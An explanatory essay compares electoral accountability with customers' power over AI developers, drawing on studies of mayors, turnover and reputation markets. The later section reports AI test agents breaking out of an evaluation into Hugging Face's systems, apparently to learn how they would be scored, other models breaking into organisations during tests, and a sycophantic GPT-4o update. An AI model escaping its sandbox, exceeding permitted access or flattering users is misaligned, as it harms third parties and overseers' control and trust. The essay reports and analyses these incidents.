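In the first example of the hundred towns, if voters could learn every mayor's type before the election, bad mayors would have no reason to work. Voters would select better mayors, but the number of good results over two terms would fall from 122 to 104.

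Better reasoning can do harm as well, as it did in the towns with weak challengers, where voters who looked ahead kept idle mayors.

Ignorance helps in these examples, but not in general. If voters learned what a president had done to prepare for floods, rather than what type of president he was, they could reward him for preparing.

### How much noise elections can bear

The hundred towns also give a way to compare what irrelevant events do to sanctioning and to selection. Suppose such events turn a share $n$ of elections into coin tosses, while voters in the rest still judge mayors by their roads. A bad mayor's effort then affects his chance of re-election only in the remaining elections. With re-election worth 1, his best effort falls from 0.5 to

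$$e = \frac{1-n}{2}.$$

The table shows how many more towns have good roads than would without an election.

| Elections decided by a coin toss | First term, from sanctioning | Second term, from selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 |
| 20% | 24 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 9 |

Sanctioning weakens in direct proportion to the noise. Selection holds up better at first, because fewer bad mayors imitate good ones, which makes good roads stronger evidence of a good mayor. If re-election were worth 2, then without noise all bad mayors would pass as good ones, so a little noise would improve selection. With 20% of elections decided by chance, selection would add about 4 towns with good roads in the second term instead of none, but 12 fewer towns would have good roads in the first.

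Football would add very little noise even if the original estimate were right. Andrew Gelman pointed out in Good Authority that the estimate applies to counties, and that a game would move the vote in a whole state by at most 0.2%. If incumbents' vote shares follow a bell curve with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a shift of 0.2 points changes the winner in about 7 elections in 1,000. The estimates for American governors suggest that other influences matter far more.

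Making office more valuable can offset the effect of noise on effort. If half of all elections were coin tosses, doubling the value of re-election would bring bad mayors back to an effort of 0.5. But it could also make the disaster problem worse, because a president with more to lose has more reason to shift spending from barriers, which don't win votes, to relief, which does.

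## Who wins office, and what changes when the party in power is replaced

If elections select well, politicians should be more capable or more honest than the average citizen, and a government that replaces an unpopular one should usually be better. Researchers can check both predictions using data on politicians' abilities and on what happened after governments changed.

### Who stands, who gets nominated and who wins

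A person reaches office when she decides to stand, a party nominates her, and voters elect her. *Who Runs?*, a study of honesty and self-selection into politics, notes that parties choose the candidates in almost all democracies, so the quality of the nominees and of voters' information limits how well general elections can select. Researchers who compare politicians with the public measure the combined effect of all three decisions.

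Suppose 20% of adults would make able mayors, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that able people are twice as likely as others to seek office, and that parties are twice as likely to nominate an able applicant as a less able one. Each step doubles the odds, first to 1 to 2 and then to 1 to 1, so half of the nominees are able. If voters chose between nominees by tossing a coin, half of all mayors would be able, a higher share than among the public, even though voters had not favored able candidates.

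Economists had reasons to expect politics to appeal more to less competent people. An engineer with a high salary gives up more to become a councillor than someone with poor job prospects does. She also benefits from good government even if other people do the work of governing.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators with the people they represent, using data on the abilities and social background of the whole population. The politicians had higher ability, including higher cognitive and leadership scores. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for family background, so a privileged upbringing does not explain it.

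Sweden gets able politicians without recruiting them all from its elite. Dal Bó and colleagues find that politicians' parents were spread remarkably evenly across incomes and occupations. There was little conflict between competence and social representation, mainly because the politicians from poorer homes were also unusually able.

In 1993, Sweden's Social Democratic Party required its local branches to alternate men and women on the ballot. In *Gender quotas and the crisis of the mediocre man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) found that male politicians became more competent where the quota had brought in the most women, although critics of such quotas worry that they exclude able men to make room for less able women. The study used earnings records to measure the competence of politicians from seven parties in 290 municipalities over ten elections.

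Besley and colleagues argue that much of this improvement came from mediocre male leaders resigning. A mediocre leader has a reason to keep abler colleagues off the ballot, because one of them might replace him. Once he leaves, the party can nominate better people. Voters then get abler politicians even if they are no better at recognising ability than before.

Earnings and education are imperfect measures of how well someone will govern. Carreri (2021) cites a growing body of research suggesting that human capital, the usual measure of politicians' competence, is inadequate. An able lawyer may run a town badly, or use his ability to benefit himself. In the Brazilian audits, mayors' education was unrelated to the number of violations auditors found.

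### Where parties send their best candidates

Voters can influence nominations if parties expect to lose votes by choosing bad candidates. *Competing on Good Politicians* (Galasso and Nannicini, 2011) models parties that can nominate either experts or loyalists. Voters care about national policy and the quality of their local candidate, but experts are harder for parties to recruit.

Suppose a party would get 3 percentage points more of the vote by running an expert instead of a loyalist. In a district where it expects 65% with a loyalist, running the expert would not change who wins. In a district where it expects 49%, the expert would win a seat the party would otherwise lose. A party with only a few experts will therefore run them in the closest districts, and voters in safe districts will get loyalists even if they care just as much about quality.

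Italian members of parliament fit this prediction. Galasso and Nannicini find that candidates with more schooling, higher previous earnings or experience in local government were more likely to run in contestable districts. A 2009 working paper version of their *Competing on Good Politicians* also reports that members from these districts missed fewer parliamentary votes or sittings, and attributes this more to the kind of person elected than to the wish to be re-elected.

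A close race can improve government even if voters never reject a bad candidate, because parties have already kept bad candidates out. This is selection, but parties select well because they could lose the seat. Safe districts may be left worse off, because if the number of able candidates is fixed, each one a contested district gains must come from another district.

### Better pay for Italian mayors

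Barro thought that paying politicians more would help voters control them, since they would have more to lose. Higher pay may also attract better candidates. Researchers can compare the two effects in Italy, because mayors' salaries there jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (Gagliarducci and Nannicini, 2013) uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns on either side of 5,000 inhabitants, the only threshold where the effect of pay can be isolated. A town of 4,990 people should be much like a town of 5,010, except that the second pays its mayor more.

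Higher salaries attracted better-educated candidates for mayor. Better-paid mayors also reduced the size of the municipal administration, which Gagliarducci and Nannicini attribute to greater efficiency.

To find out why, they used Italy's two-term limit, since a higher salary gives a mayor in his last term no reason to work for re-election. Suppose that better-paid mayors ran their towns 5% more cheaply in their first term and 4% more cheaply in their second. The 4% would reflect the kind of person the salary had attracted, and the remaining 1% the wish to keep it. (This works only if the same mayors are in both groups, since voters have already screened those who reach a second term.)

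These figures are invented, but Gagliarducci and Nannicini similarly conclude that most of the effect came from more competent people entering office, and less from the incentive to win re-election. The finding applies to towns of about 5,000 people, and a pay rise for national politicians might attract different candidates. A smaller administration benefits voters only if services do not suffer.

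### A coin toss for Spanish mayors

Honesty is harder to measure than education, because dishonest people have a reason to hide their dishonesty. Americans have a low opinion of their politicians' honesty. *Who Runs?* cites a 2015 Gallup survey in which members of Congress ranked second to last for honesty among 21 professions, ahead of only lobbyists.

Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, gave Spanish mayors an opportunity to lie. The mayors tossed a coin to find out whether they would receive a report, and told the researchers the result themselves. Nobody could check an individual mayor's answer, but about half of all the tosses should have come up heads. If $h$ is the share of mayors who report heads, the share of those with tails who lied is

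$$\frac{h - 0.5}{0.5} = 2h - 1.$$

For example, if 60 of 100 mayors reported heads, about 10 of the 50 who tossed tails, or one in five, must have lied.

Janezic and Gallego find that a large share of mayors lied. Members of the two major parties lied more than other mayors, while men and women were equally likely to lie. Mayors who told the truth were less likely to win re-election, which suggests that dishonesty might help politicians stay in office.

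The test probably understates any such advantage, because some of the mayors who would have lied tossed heads and did not need to. In the example, 20 mayors in 100 are willing to lie, and all 20 report heads, along with 40 honest mayors. Suppose 80% of the dishonest mayors and 50% of the honest ones win re-election. Of the mayors who reported heads, 60% would then win, compared with 50% of those who reported tails. The test would show a difference of 10 points, when the real difference between dishonest and honest mayors is 30.

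But the link does not show that lying wins elections, because mayors from the major parties lied more and their parties may also have helped them win. A mayor who lies about a coin toss to get a report also may not steal public money. Still, the result gives no sign that Spanish voters were removing dishonest mayors. Voters could not see the coin toss, and what they saw of the mayors in office did not lead them to favour the ones who told the truth.

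### National governments that lost close elections

Even if voters are poor judges of character, replacing a government may help. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) studied 2,488 national elections in 201 countries and territories between 1946 and 2018. They count an election as a turnover if the party or candidate in power fails to win the most seats in parliament or the most votes for president.

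Governments often lose because the economy is doing badly, so Marx and colleagues compare elections that the government barely lost with elections it barely won. For each outcome $Y$, such as inflation, they take the average over the four years after the election and subtract the value in the year before it:

$$\Delta Y = \frac{Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 + Y_4}{4} - Y_{-1}.$$

The table shows how much a defeat changed this figure, in standard deviations.

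| | Effect of the government's defeat | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 0.04 higher | No |
| Inflation | 0.43 lower | Yes |
| Unemployment | 0.22 lower | No |
| Trade as a share of GDP | 0.25 higher | Yes |
| These four combined | 0.27 better | Yes |
| Human development (income, health and education) | 0.20 higher | No |
| Quality of democracy | 0.19 higher | Yes |
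| Overall index | 0.28 better | Yes |

If changes in performance follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 would move a country from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile. The effect was small at first and grew until the third year.

Experts may rate a country as more democratic because they know its government lost, which would bias the democracy scores. Without those scores, the overall effect rises to 0.35. Governments can also rig close elections, and suspiciously few of the elections that experts rated as unfair ended in a narrow defeat for the government. The results hold without the elections rated as unfair.

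A close race is also more likely when the government is weak, and a weak government may attract strong challengers. Marx and colleagues tested whether this explains their results. They looked at elections held when world oil prices had been bad for the country, since some of those governments were in trouble through no fault of their own. The estimated benefit of changing governments in these elections was between 0.13 and 0.19. When they extended their estimates to all elections decided by up to 10 points, it was between 0.16 and 0.18. Changing governments still seems to help in both cases, though by less than in the closest races.

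### New incentives or better leaders

Marx and colleagues doubt that these gains mean voters had selected better leaders. They cannot observe a leader's quality, so they use the change in the winner's vote share at the next election as a rough measure, and new leaders did no better on it than re-elected ones.

Marx and colleagues estimate that new leaders gained no more votes at the next election than re-elected ones did, but this is weak evidence that the two groups did not differ in quality. They also estimate that countries did better under new leaders, so either voters barely rewarded the improvement or votes are too noisy to detect it. If votes are that noisy, they may also be too noisy to detect a difference in quality.

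The better evidence for incentives comes from corruption. Under new governments, measures of perceived corruption and accountability improved by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations, and the gap with re-elected governments grew during the term. A measure of actual corruption incidents improved by only 0.12, which could be chance.

Marx and colleagues suggest that new leaders work harder because voters have not yet formed an opinion of them. After several terms, one more good or bad result changes voters' opinions very little, as with the mayor whose reputation could survive a failure after two successes. Leaders who barely survive an election may also expect to lose the next one and see little point in trying. Legal term limits are not the main reason, because turnover also improved overall performance by 0.22 in parliamentary systems, where leaders almost never face such limits.

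In Acharya and colleagues' model, too, voters get a harder-working government when they replace a long-serving one, even though all politicians are identical.

Policy also changed more under new governments. They seem to have concentrated on whatever was going wrong, and did not consistently move taxes, spending or debt in one direction. Turnover reduced inflation by 0.92 standard deviations where it had been high before the election, but had almost no effect where it had been low. The pattern for unemployment was similar. High inflation might have fallen anyway, but governments that narrowly won re-election started with the same problem and made less progress.

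### New mayors and new headmasters

In Brazilian towns, a change of the party in power lowered pupils' test scores. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) also compares close elections, in this case for mayor. Scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where the party in power narrowly lost than where it narrowly won.

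Municipalities run most of Brazil's primary schools, and politicians appoint about 60% of the headmasters. In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues report what happened in the year after the 2008 and 2012 elections.

| | Effect of a new party in the town hall |
|---|---|
| Schools with a new headmaster | 28 percentage points more |
| Teachers new to their school | 11 percentage points more |
| Fourth-grade test scores | 0.08 standard deviations lower |
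| Eighth-grade test scores | 0.05 standard deviations lower |

A fall of 0.08 standard deviations in test scores would move a fourth-grader from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. That is a small drop for one child, but Akhtari and colleagues point out that some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes, raise scores by only 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations.

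A new mayor had no effect on staff turnover or test scores in schools that the municipality did not control, most of them private or state-run. If a local recession or a crime wave had caused both the election result and the lower scores in municipal schools, scores should have fallen in these other schools too.

The new mayors did not deprive the schools of money. Education's share of the budget rose for a time, probably because replacing staff is expensive. Scores fell whether the new party was on the left or the right, so a change in ideology does not explain the fall.

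Headmasters in towns where the party in power changed had on average 1.8 years less experience in the job than those elsewhere, and teachers were less educated. These differences were too small to explain the whole fall in scores. Staff also reported fewer school programmes, less training and less cooperation with colleagues, which suggests that the upheaval itself did harm. Scores still seemed lower three and five years after the 2008 election, but those estimates are too imprecise to show whether the damage lasted.

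Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

Disruption can begin before the new mayor takes office. Brazil votes in October and mayors start in January, so a defeated mayor governs for about three more months with no election to face, like a last-term officeholder in Barro's model. According to *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*, a summary on the Journal of Politics blog, an incumbent's defeat makes municipal employees more likely to resign and causes a significant drop in healthcare services. At the start of the new term, hiring of temporary workers is 99% higher on average when the incumbent has lost.

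### Why turnover can help a country and hurt its schools

Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. A new national government can change trade policy or bring down inflation without replacing a single teacher. Marx and colleagues find no sign that turnover damaged national bureaucracies, and they estimate a small improvement that could be due to chance. A new Brazilian mayor controls who runs the schools but has no control over trade or inflation.

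The timing also differs, since test scores fell within a year, when the national gains were still small. National governments may also cause disruption in their first year and make up for it by the third, which a four-year average would not show.

The harm from turnover in Brazil seems to depend on how many jobs a mayor can hand out. Akhtari and colleagues cite Ferreira and Gyourko's finding that a change in the mayor's party had no effect on crime rates in American cities. They take this as a sign that turnover does harm only where politicians have as much power over public employees as they do in Brazil.

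The threat to replace a mayor is also less credible if replacing him disrupts public services. In the version of the hundred towns where voters missed one good result in five, a mayor who seemed to have failed had a 16% chance of being a good type, and his challenger had a 40% chance. If a change of mayor also disrupts the schools, and voters mind this as much as a 30-percentage-point fall in the chance of good roads, they value the challenger as if he had a 10% chance of being good and caused no disruption. Because this is below the mayor's 16%, voters keep the mayor, and bad mayors stop making any effort, as they did where challengers were weak.

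A mayor could exploit this by giving school jobs to loyal supporters who would quit or be removed if he lost. Voters who disliked him might then reelect him to protect the schools.

Protecting headmasters and teachers from dismissal after an election would make changing mayors less harmful to voters. But it would also make it harder for a new mayor to remove staff who perform poorly, and senior officials in Brazil already tended to keep their jobs after bad audits.

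## Customers who can leave an AI developer

Customers of an artificial intelligence (AI) company can leave whenever they like, while voters have to wait for an election to dismiss a mayor. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, a chatbot made by OpenAI, can cancel today and sign up for Claude, made by its rival Anthropic. If OpenAI fears losing customers this way, it has a reason to behave well, just as a mayor who fears losing the next election does.

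A mayor who loses 5 votes in every 100 may lose his office, or lose nothing if his majority is large. A company that loses 5 customers in every 100 loses roughly 5% of its sales. Even a small group of customers can therefore reduce a company's sales by leaving, but they cannot put it out of business.

### Why an honest seller must earn a profit

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, buyers cannot judge a product before they pay for it, no court enforces the seller's promises, and managers care only about money. All firms are alike, as politicians are in Ferejohn's model, so buyers can control them only by sanctioning them. Quality does not depend on luck, so a buyer who gets a bad product knows the firm cheated. Every other buyer hears about it, and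 nobody trusts the firm again.

Even this is not enough if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production. A firm that makes no profit on honest sales has nothing to lose if its customers leave, so it cheats. Buyers have to pay more than honest production costs, so that the firm has future profits to lose. Voters in Barro's model have the same reason to pay politicians well. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

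Suppose it costs an AI developer $140 a year to serve a customer if it tests its models carefully, and $100 if it doesn't. Let $m$ be its yearly profit on a customer when it tests carefully, $s$ the $40 it can save by cheating, and $r$ the yearly interest rate. Honest work brings in $m$ every year, which is worth $m/r$ today. Cheating brings in $m + s$ for one year and then nothing. The developer stays honest if

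$$\frac{m}{r} > \frac{m+s}{1+r}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad m > rs.$$

At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of just over $4 per customer is enough. But if only a share $q$ of customers leave when they find out, the profit has to exceed $rs/q$. The profit also has to be larger if customers take longer to find out, because the developer can cheat for longer.

| What customers do | Yearly profit per customer needed to keep the developer honest |
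|---|---|
| All leave after one year | $4 |
| All leave after five years | $24 |
| One in ten leaves after one year | $40 |

Some AI developers probably have enough to lose. Many developers publish models that anyone can download and run, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models closed and sell access. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, yet customers still do most of their work on closed models. Part of the higher price covers the cost of training the model. The developer has already spent that money and cannot recover it by leaving the market, so in Klein and Leffler's model it can still lose that part of its income.

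The remaining conditions concern the customers, who must have an alternative, be willing to switch, learn what the developer did and care about it.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to an organisation that gets worse. Members or customers can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). He pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints stop. Competition can also hide a problem that all firms share. If 100,000 people leave OpenAI for Anthropic over some practice, and 100,000 switch the other way over the same practice, neither company's sales fall.

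Customers' threat to leave after one disappointment has to be credible, like the voter's threat in Fearon's model. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner 2002) shows how rival firms can make it credible. In Hörner's model, good firms can choose to work hard, bad firms never do, and hard work sometimes fails.

Suppose half of all firms are good, and that a good firm that works hard satisfies customers 90% of the time, while a bad one satisfies them 60% of the time. After ten successes, the probability that a firm is good is 98%. If it then fails once, the probability is still 94%. Without a rival, customers would blame the failure on bad luck and stay. The firm would soon realise that it could stop working hard, like the mayor whose early successes protected him.

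But a rival that has just succeeded for the eleventh time has a 99% probability of being good, so customers move to it even though they still think well of the firm they are leaving. Elections rarely offer such a choice because the challenger usually has no record in the office, while competing firms all do the job and build up records at the same time.

This discipline is harsh on good firms. In the example, only 35% of them get through ten periods without a failure, and the rest lose their customers. Hörner also describes equilibria in which a firm that has failed cuts its price and keeps some of its customers, as lawyers and consultants do. Firms then have less reason to work hard to avoid failure.

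The result does not hold if switching is expensive or laborious. In the example, the rival would satisfy a customer only 1.6 percentage points more often than the firm that failed, so a customer who had to rewrite software or retrain staff would not switch. Competition may be even weaker with only two firms, since each may expect to regain customers when the other fails. *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies that case, in which consumers discipline one firm by switching to the other, much as voters do with two parties.

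### Rivals exist, but not everyone moves

AI customers have alternatives. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median leader led for about seven weeks.

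Some of the models counted replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 157.9 on the index, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, too close to GPT-5.5 Pro to tell the two apart given the uncertainty in the scores. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI that month would therefore have given up very little ability. The index does not measure how carefully a company tests its models, so the customer could not use it to judge whether he would be moving to a safer one.

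Many individual users already have accounts with several companies. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chatbots in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two companies' chatbots in the past six months, and 53% at least three. Average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was almost identical.

| | 69 ChatGPT subscribers | 18 Claude subscribers |
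|---|---|---|
| Keep the same plan | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Take a cheaper plan | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Stop using AI | 14.5% | 5.6% |

If people acted on these answers, a developer would have good reason to fear its customers. But respondents give up nothing by answering a survey this way, and voters punish corrupt candidates far more in surveys than in elections. Awan and colleagues also recruited mostly through technology forums, where people are more likely than most to try new products. Even among these respondents, habit seemed to matter. Users whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.2 out of 5, while those who had started with another rated it 2.8.

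Businesses spread their AI use around less than these users do. Demirer and colleagues used records from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, two marketplaces through which firms connect their own software to AI models. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, though those models could come from the same developer. Most firms that used more than one still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the others.

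Over a longer period, however, business customers do switch developers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Some customers only switched versions, since Anthropic's new Sonnet models took most of their business from older ones. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, because its customers can reach hundreds of models through one connection.

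Other firms may find it harder to leave. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that switching becomes hard once users have built their work around a model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that many business customers depend on one provider because of their data and specialised tools, but adds that software for routing requests between models may reduce that dependence. Neither study measures how hard switching is, but Hörner's result suggests that even a small obstacle could be enough to make customers who already trust a developer forgive a failure.

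### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

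The attack comes close to the situation in Klein and Leffler's model. A developer had failed to control its product, the news was public within weeks, and customers could switch to equally capable rivals. Yet OpenAI's sales apparently kept growing. The Business Times reported in mid-August that its revenue was running at over $40 billion a year, and Axios reported on 29 September that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

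These figures come from unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured revenue in the same way. A rise of 75% in under seven weeks is also a reason for caution. If the figures are roughly right, too few customers left to shrink the company, but customers could still have punished it on a smaller scale. For example, if revenue would have reached $75 billion without the attack, customers took away $5 billion even though sales rose. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, which probably attracted business.

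OpenAI has no comparison group like the Brazilian mayors whose audit reports came out after the election. Anthropic cannot serve as one, because it disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. A customer who cared about such failures could not be sure that moving to Anthropic would help. Mexican voters who learned that their mayor was corrupt but also distrusted the challengers were in a similar position, and some of them did not vote.

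### A boycott in numbers

The QuitGPT campaign began in late January 2026. Its organisers asked people to cancel ChatGPT and suggested Claude or Google's Gemini instead. They objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political fund supporting President Trump, and to US immigration authorities using a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* adds a later grievance about OpenAI's reported deal with the Pentagon, which had asked AI companies for access to their technology. Anthropic had already refused to give unrestricted access.

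By 12 February, over 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. That was about one for every 53,000 of ChatGPT's nearly 900 million weekly users. The campaign later claimed 700,000 pledges, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* says nobody could verify that number. If all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for good, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $40 billion reported in August.

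A boycott can still matter as voice. The sociologist Dana Fisher, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy, thinks that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that a larger one can put pressure on it. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the campaign was still attracting attention in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. Investors may worry about a company's reputation before its sales suffer.

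People also leave for several reasons at once, which makes exit hard to interpret. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already unhappy with ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers when he heard about the donation and cancelled his subscription. OpenAI asked departing customers what it could have done to keep them, and he answered with a political complaint. Without that question, OpenAI would have known only that he had cancelled, and could as easily have blamed the coding.

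### What ChatGPT's users rewarded

Two episodes in 2025 show that OpenAI responds quickly to its users. In April, it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users complained and shared examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

But users had also helped cause the flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had made more use of users' ratings of individual answers, and that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Voters can similarly reward incumbents who pander.

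In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and some threatened to cancel. OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o within days.

In both cases, OpenAI gave way to users who noticed a change in their own conversations. Nobody needed an investigation like METR's after the attack on Hugging Face, and the unhappy users could themselves cancel. The second protest also brought back a model known to flatter users, so following customers' wishes does not always make a product safer for them.

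### People who are harmed but buy nothing

The main weakness of this kind of control is that the people an AI system harms are often not its customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed Hugging Face but not the people who used ChatGPT to write letters. Those people could cancel their subscriptions to punish OpenAI, but Hugging Face could not do it for them.

Suppose that, for each customer, a safety test costs a developer $5 a year and prevents an expected loss of $1 to that customer and $50 to other people. The test is worth having because it prevents $51 of expected harm for $5. But a rival that skips it can charge $5 less, and a customer who moves to the rival is $4 better off. He may move even if he knows the rival skips the test, so better information does not help, and easier switching only lets him move sooner.

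The residents of Ferejohn's divided town could regain control of their mayor by judging him on the whole town's roads. AI customers would similarly have to judge a developer by the harm it does to everyone, but a customer who leaves for that reason gives up more than a voter who puts the town first. The voter gives up little because her vote alone will rarely change who becomes mayor, whereas the customer certainly loses a service he prefers, even though his leaving alone will hardly change the developer.

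The complaints that Awan and colleagues collected fit this pattern. They asked users what frustrated them most about AI chatbots and listed the ten most common themes.

| Complaint | Share of 170 answers |
|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 22.4% |
| Refusals and content filters | 15.3% |
| Forgetting earlier instructions | 10.0% |
| Limits on use | 8.8% |
| Slow answers | 8.2% |
| Ignoring instructions | 7.6% |
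| Long-winded answers | 7.6% |
| Repetition | 5.9% |
| Poor reasoning | 4.7% |
| Flattery | 2.9% |

None of the ten is about harm to anyone else. The second is a call for fewer restrictions. Some of those restrictions may protect other people, although many of these users were complaining about refusals of harmless requests. The survey asked about frustrations with the product, so it may have missed people who worry about AI's effects on others.

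Customers' interests partly overlap with the public's. A company that uses AI to handle its accounts wants a model that does not invent figures or leak data, and it will pay for one. Customers have much less reason to reward precautions against an attack on a stranger's computers.

### Whether competition rewards speed

Some critics argue that competition makes developers less careful. If the median leader on Epoch AI's index stays at the top for seven weeks, a developer that spends four extra weeks on testing could lose more than half of that time. Over the years, the market would then select for speed, because developers that test less would win the customers.

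Anthropic's safety policy gives this argument some support. The company had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had the same weakness as a voter's promise to dismiss a good mayor. It was easy to make in advance, but keeping it might only have put a rival ahead.

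The change shows that a developer thought pausing alone would do too much harm, but it doesn't show that its customers would have left. Anthropic may have been more concerned about investors or staff, or about leaving the lead to a company it considered less careful. Being first may also matter less for sales than the index suggests. Demirer and colleagues find that businesses mostly use models well below the best available, because tasks such as translation don't need better ones. Programmers use models closer to the best, so a delay would probably reduce a developer's sales to them more.

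Safety might also attract customers. QuitGPT recommended Claude partly because of Anthropic's conduct, and a company that refuses a government contract may gain the trust of people who dislike what the contract was for. But the Pentagon, a far richer customer, reportedly got a deal from OpenAI after Anthropic refused the access it wanted.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people choose a developer for its safety. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude's users gave high marks to how well it suited their work and to the quality of its answers, but safety was not among the nine possible reasons the survey offered.

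### If companies come to need people less

Customers have power over a company because it needs their money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of power could fade even if no AI system set out to seize control. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would lose less by ignoring people. Competition would also push institutions to hand more decisions to AI, because those that did not would fall behind.

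Suppose a developer gets 80% of its revenue from individuals. If 10% of them join a boycott, it loses 8% of its revenue. If individuals later provide only 10% of its revenue because most of its sales go to companies largely run by AI systems, the same boycott costs it 1%. Individuals could switch as easily as before and might be better informed, but the developer would have little reason to respond to them.

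Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. A government that depends on taxes from people's wages has to keep those people productive and reasonably content. If it depended on taxes from AI companies instead, it could neglect its people without losing revenue, as some governments with large oil revenues do. Voters might still have the legal right to dismiss it, but they would have fewer ways to resist if it ignored an election result or changed the rules.

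How far this goes depends on who owns the AI systems and what people can spend. If citizens held shares in AI companies or received part of the profits through taxes, they could remain important customers without working. Laws can also protect a right after the economic reason for granting it has gone. Most democracies, for example, let people who pay no tax vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laws and culture depend on the same institutions, so AI-driven companies could use their wealth to change them. They are forecasting an economy that does not yet exist. For now, AI developers depend on people's money, and what customers know and care about limits their control over developers.

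### Audits as a source of information

Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 can help customers learn whether a developer tested its model properly. Few can tell on their own, and without an audit they may find out only after something goes wrong. In the earlier example, a developer needed a profit of $24 per customer to stay honest if everyone left after five years, but $4 would be enough if an audit exposed the cheating within a year.

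Evidence from elections suggests that publishing a report is not enough by itself. Brazilian voters responded to audits mainly where a local radio station could spread the news, and leaflets had almost no effect in most of the experiments that tested them. Large business customers may follow such reports more closely, since they have staff to read them and can write safety requirements into their contracts. But even they have little reason to leave a developer over harm to others.

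Courts, regulators and legislators can use an audit to act on behalf of people who were harmed, even those who aren't the developer's customers. Avis and colleagues attributed most of the fall in corruption after Brazil's audits to fear of legal consequences.

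## Training, testing and replacing AI models

Customers, courts and auditors can put pressure on an AI developer, but the developer still has to get its own models to behave well. In that relationship, the developer is the principal and the model is the agent. Unlike a voter dealing with a mayor, the developer can test the model before giving it any work, look inside it, and change it.

### Training, choosing, rejecting and retiring

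People often say that developers reward and punish their models. They may mean any of four operations, none of which has to involve a threat.

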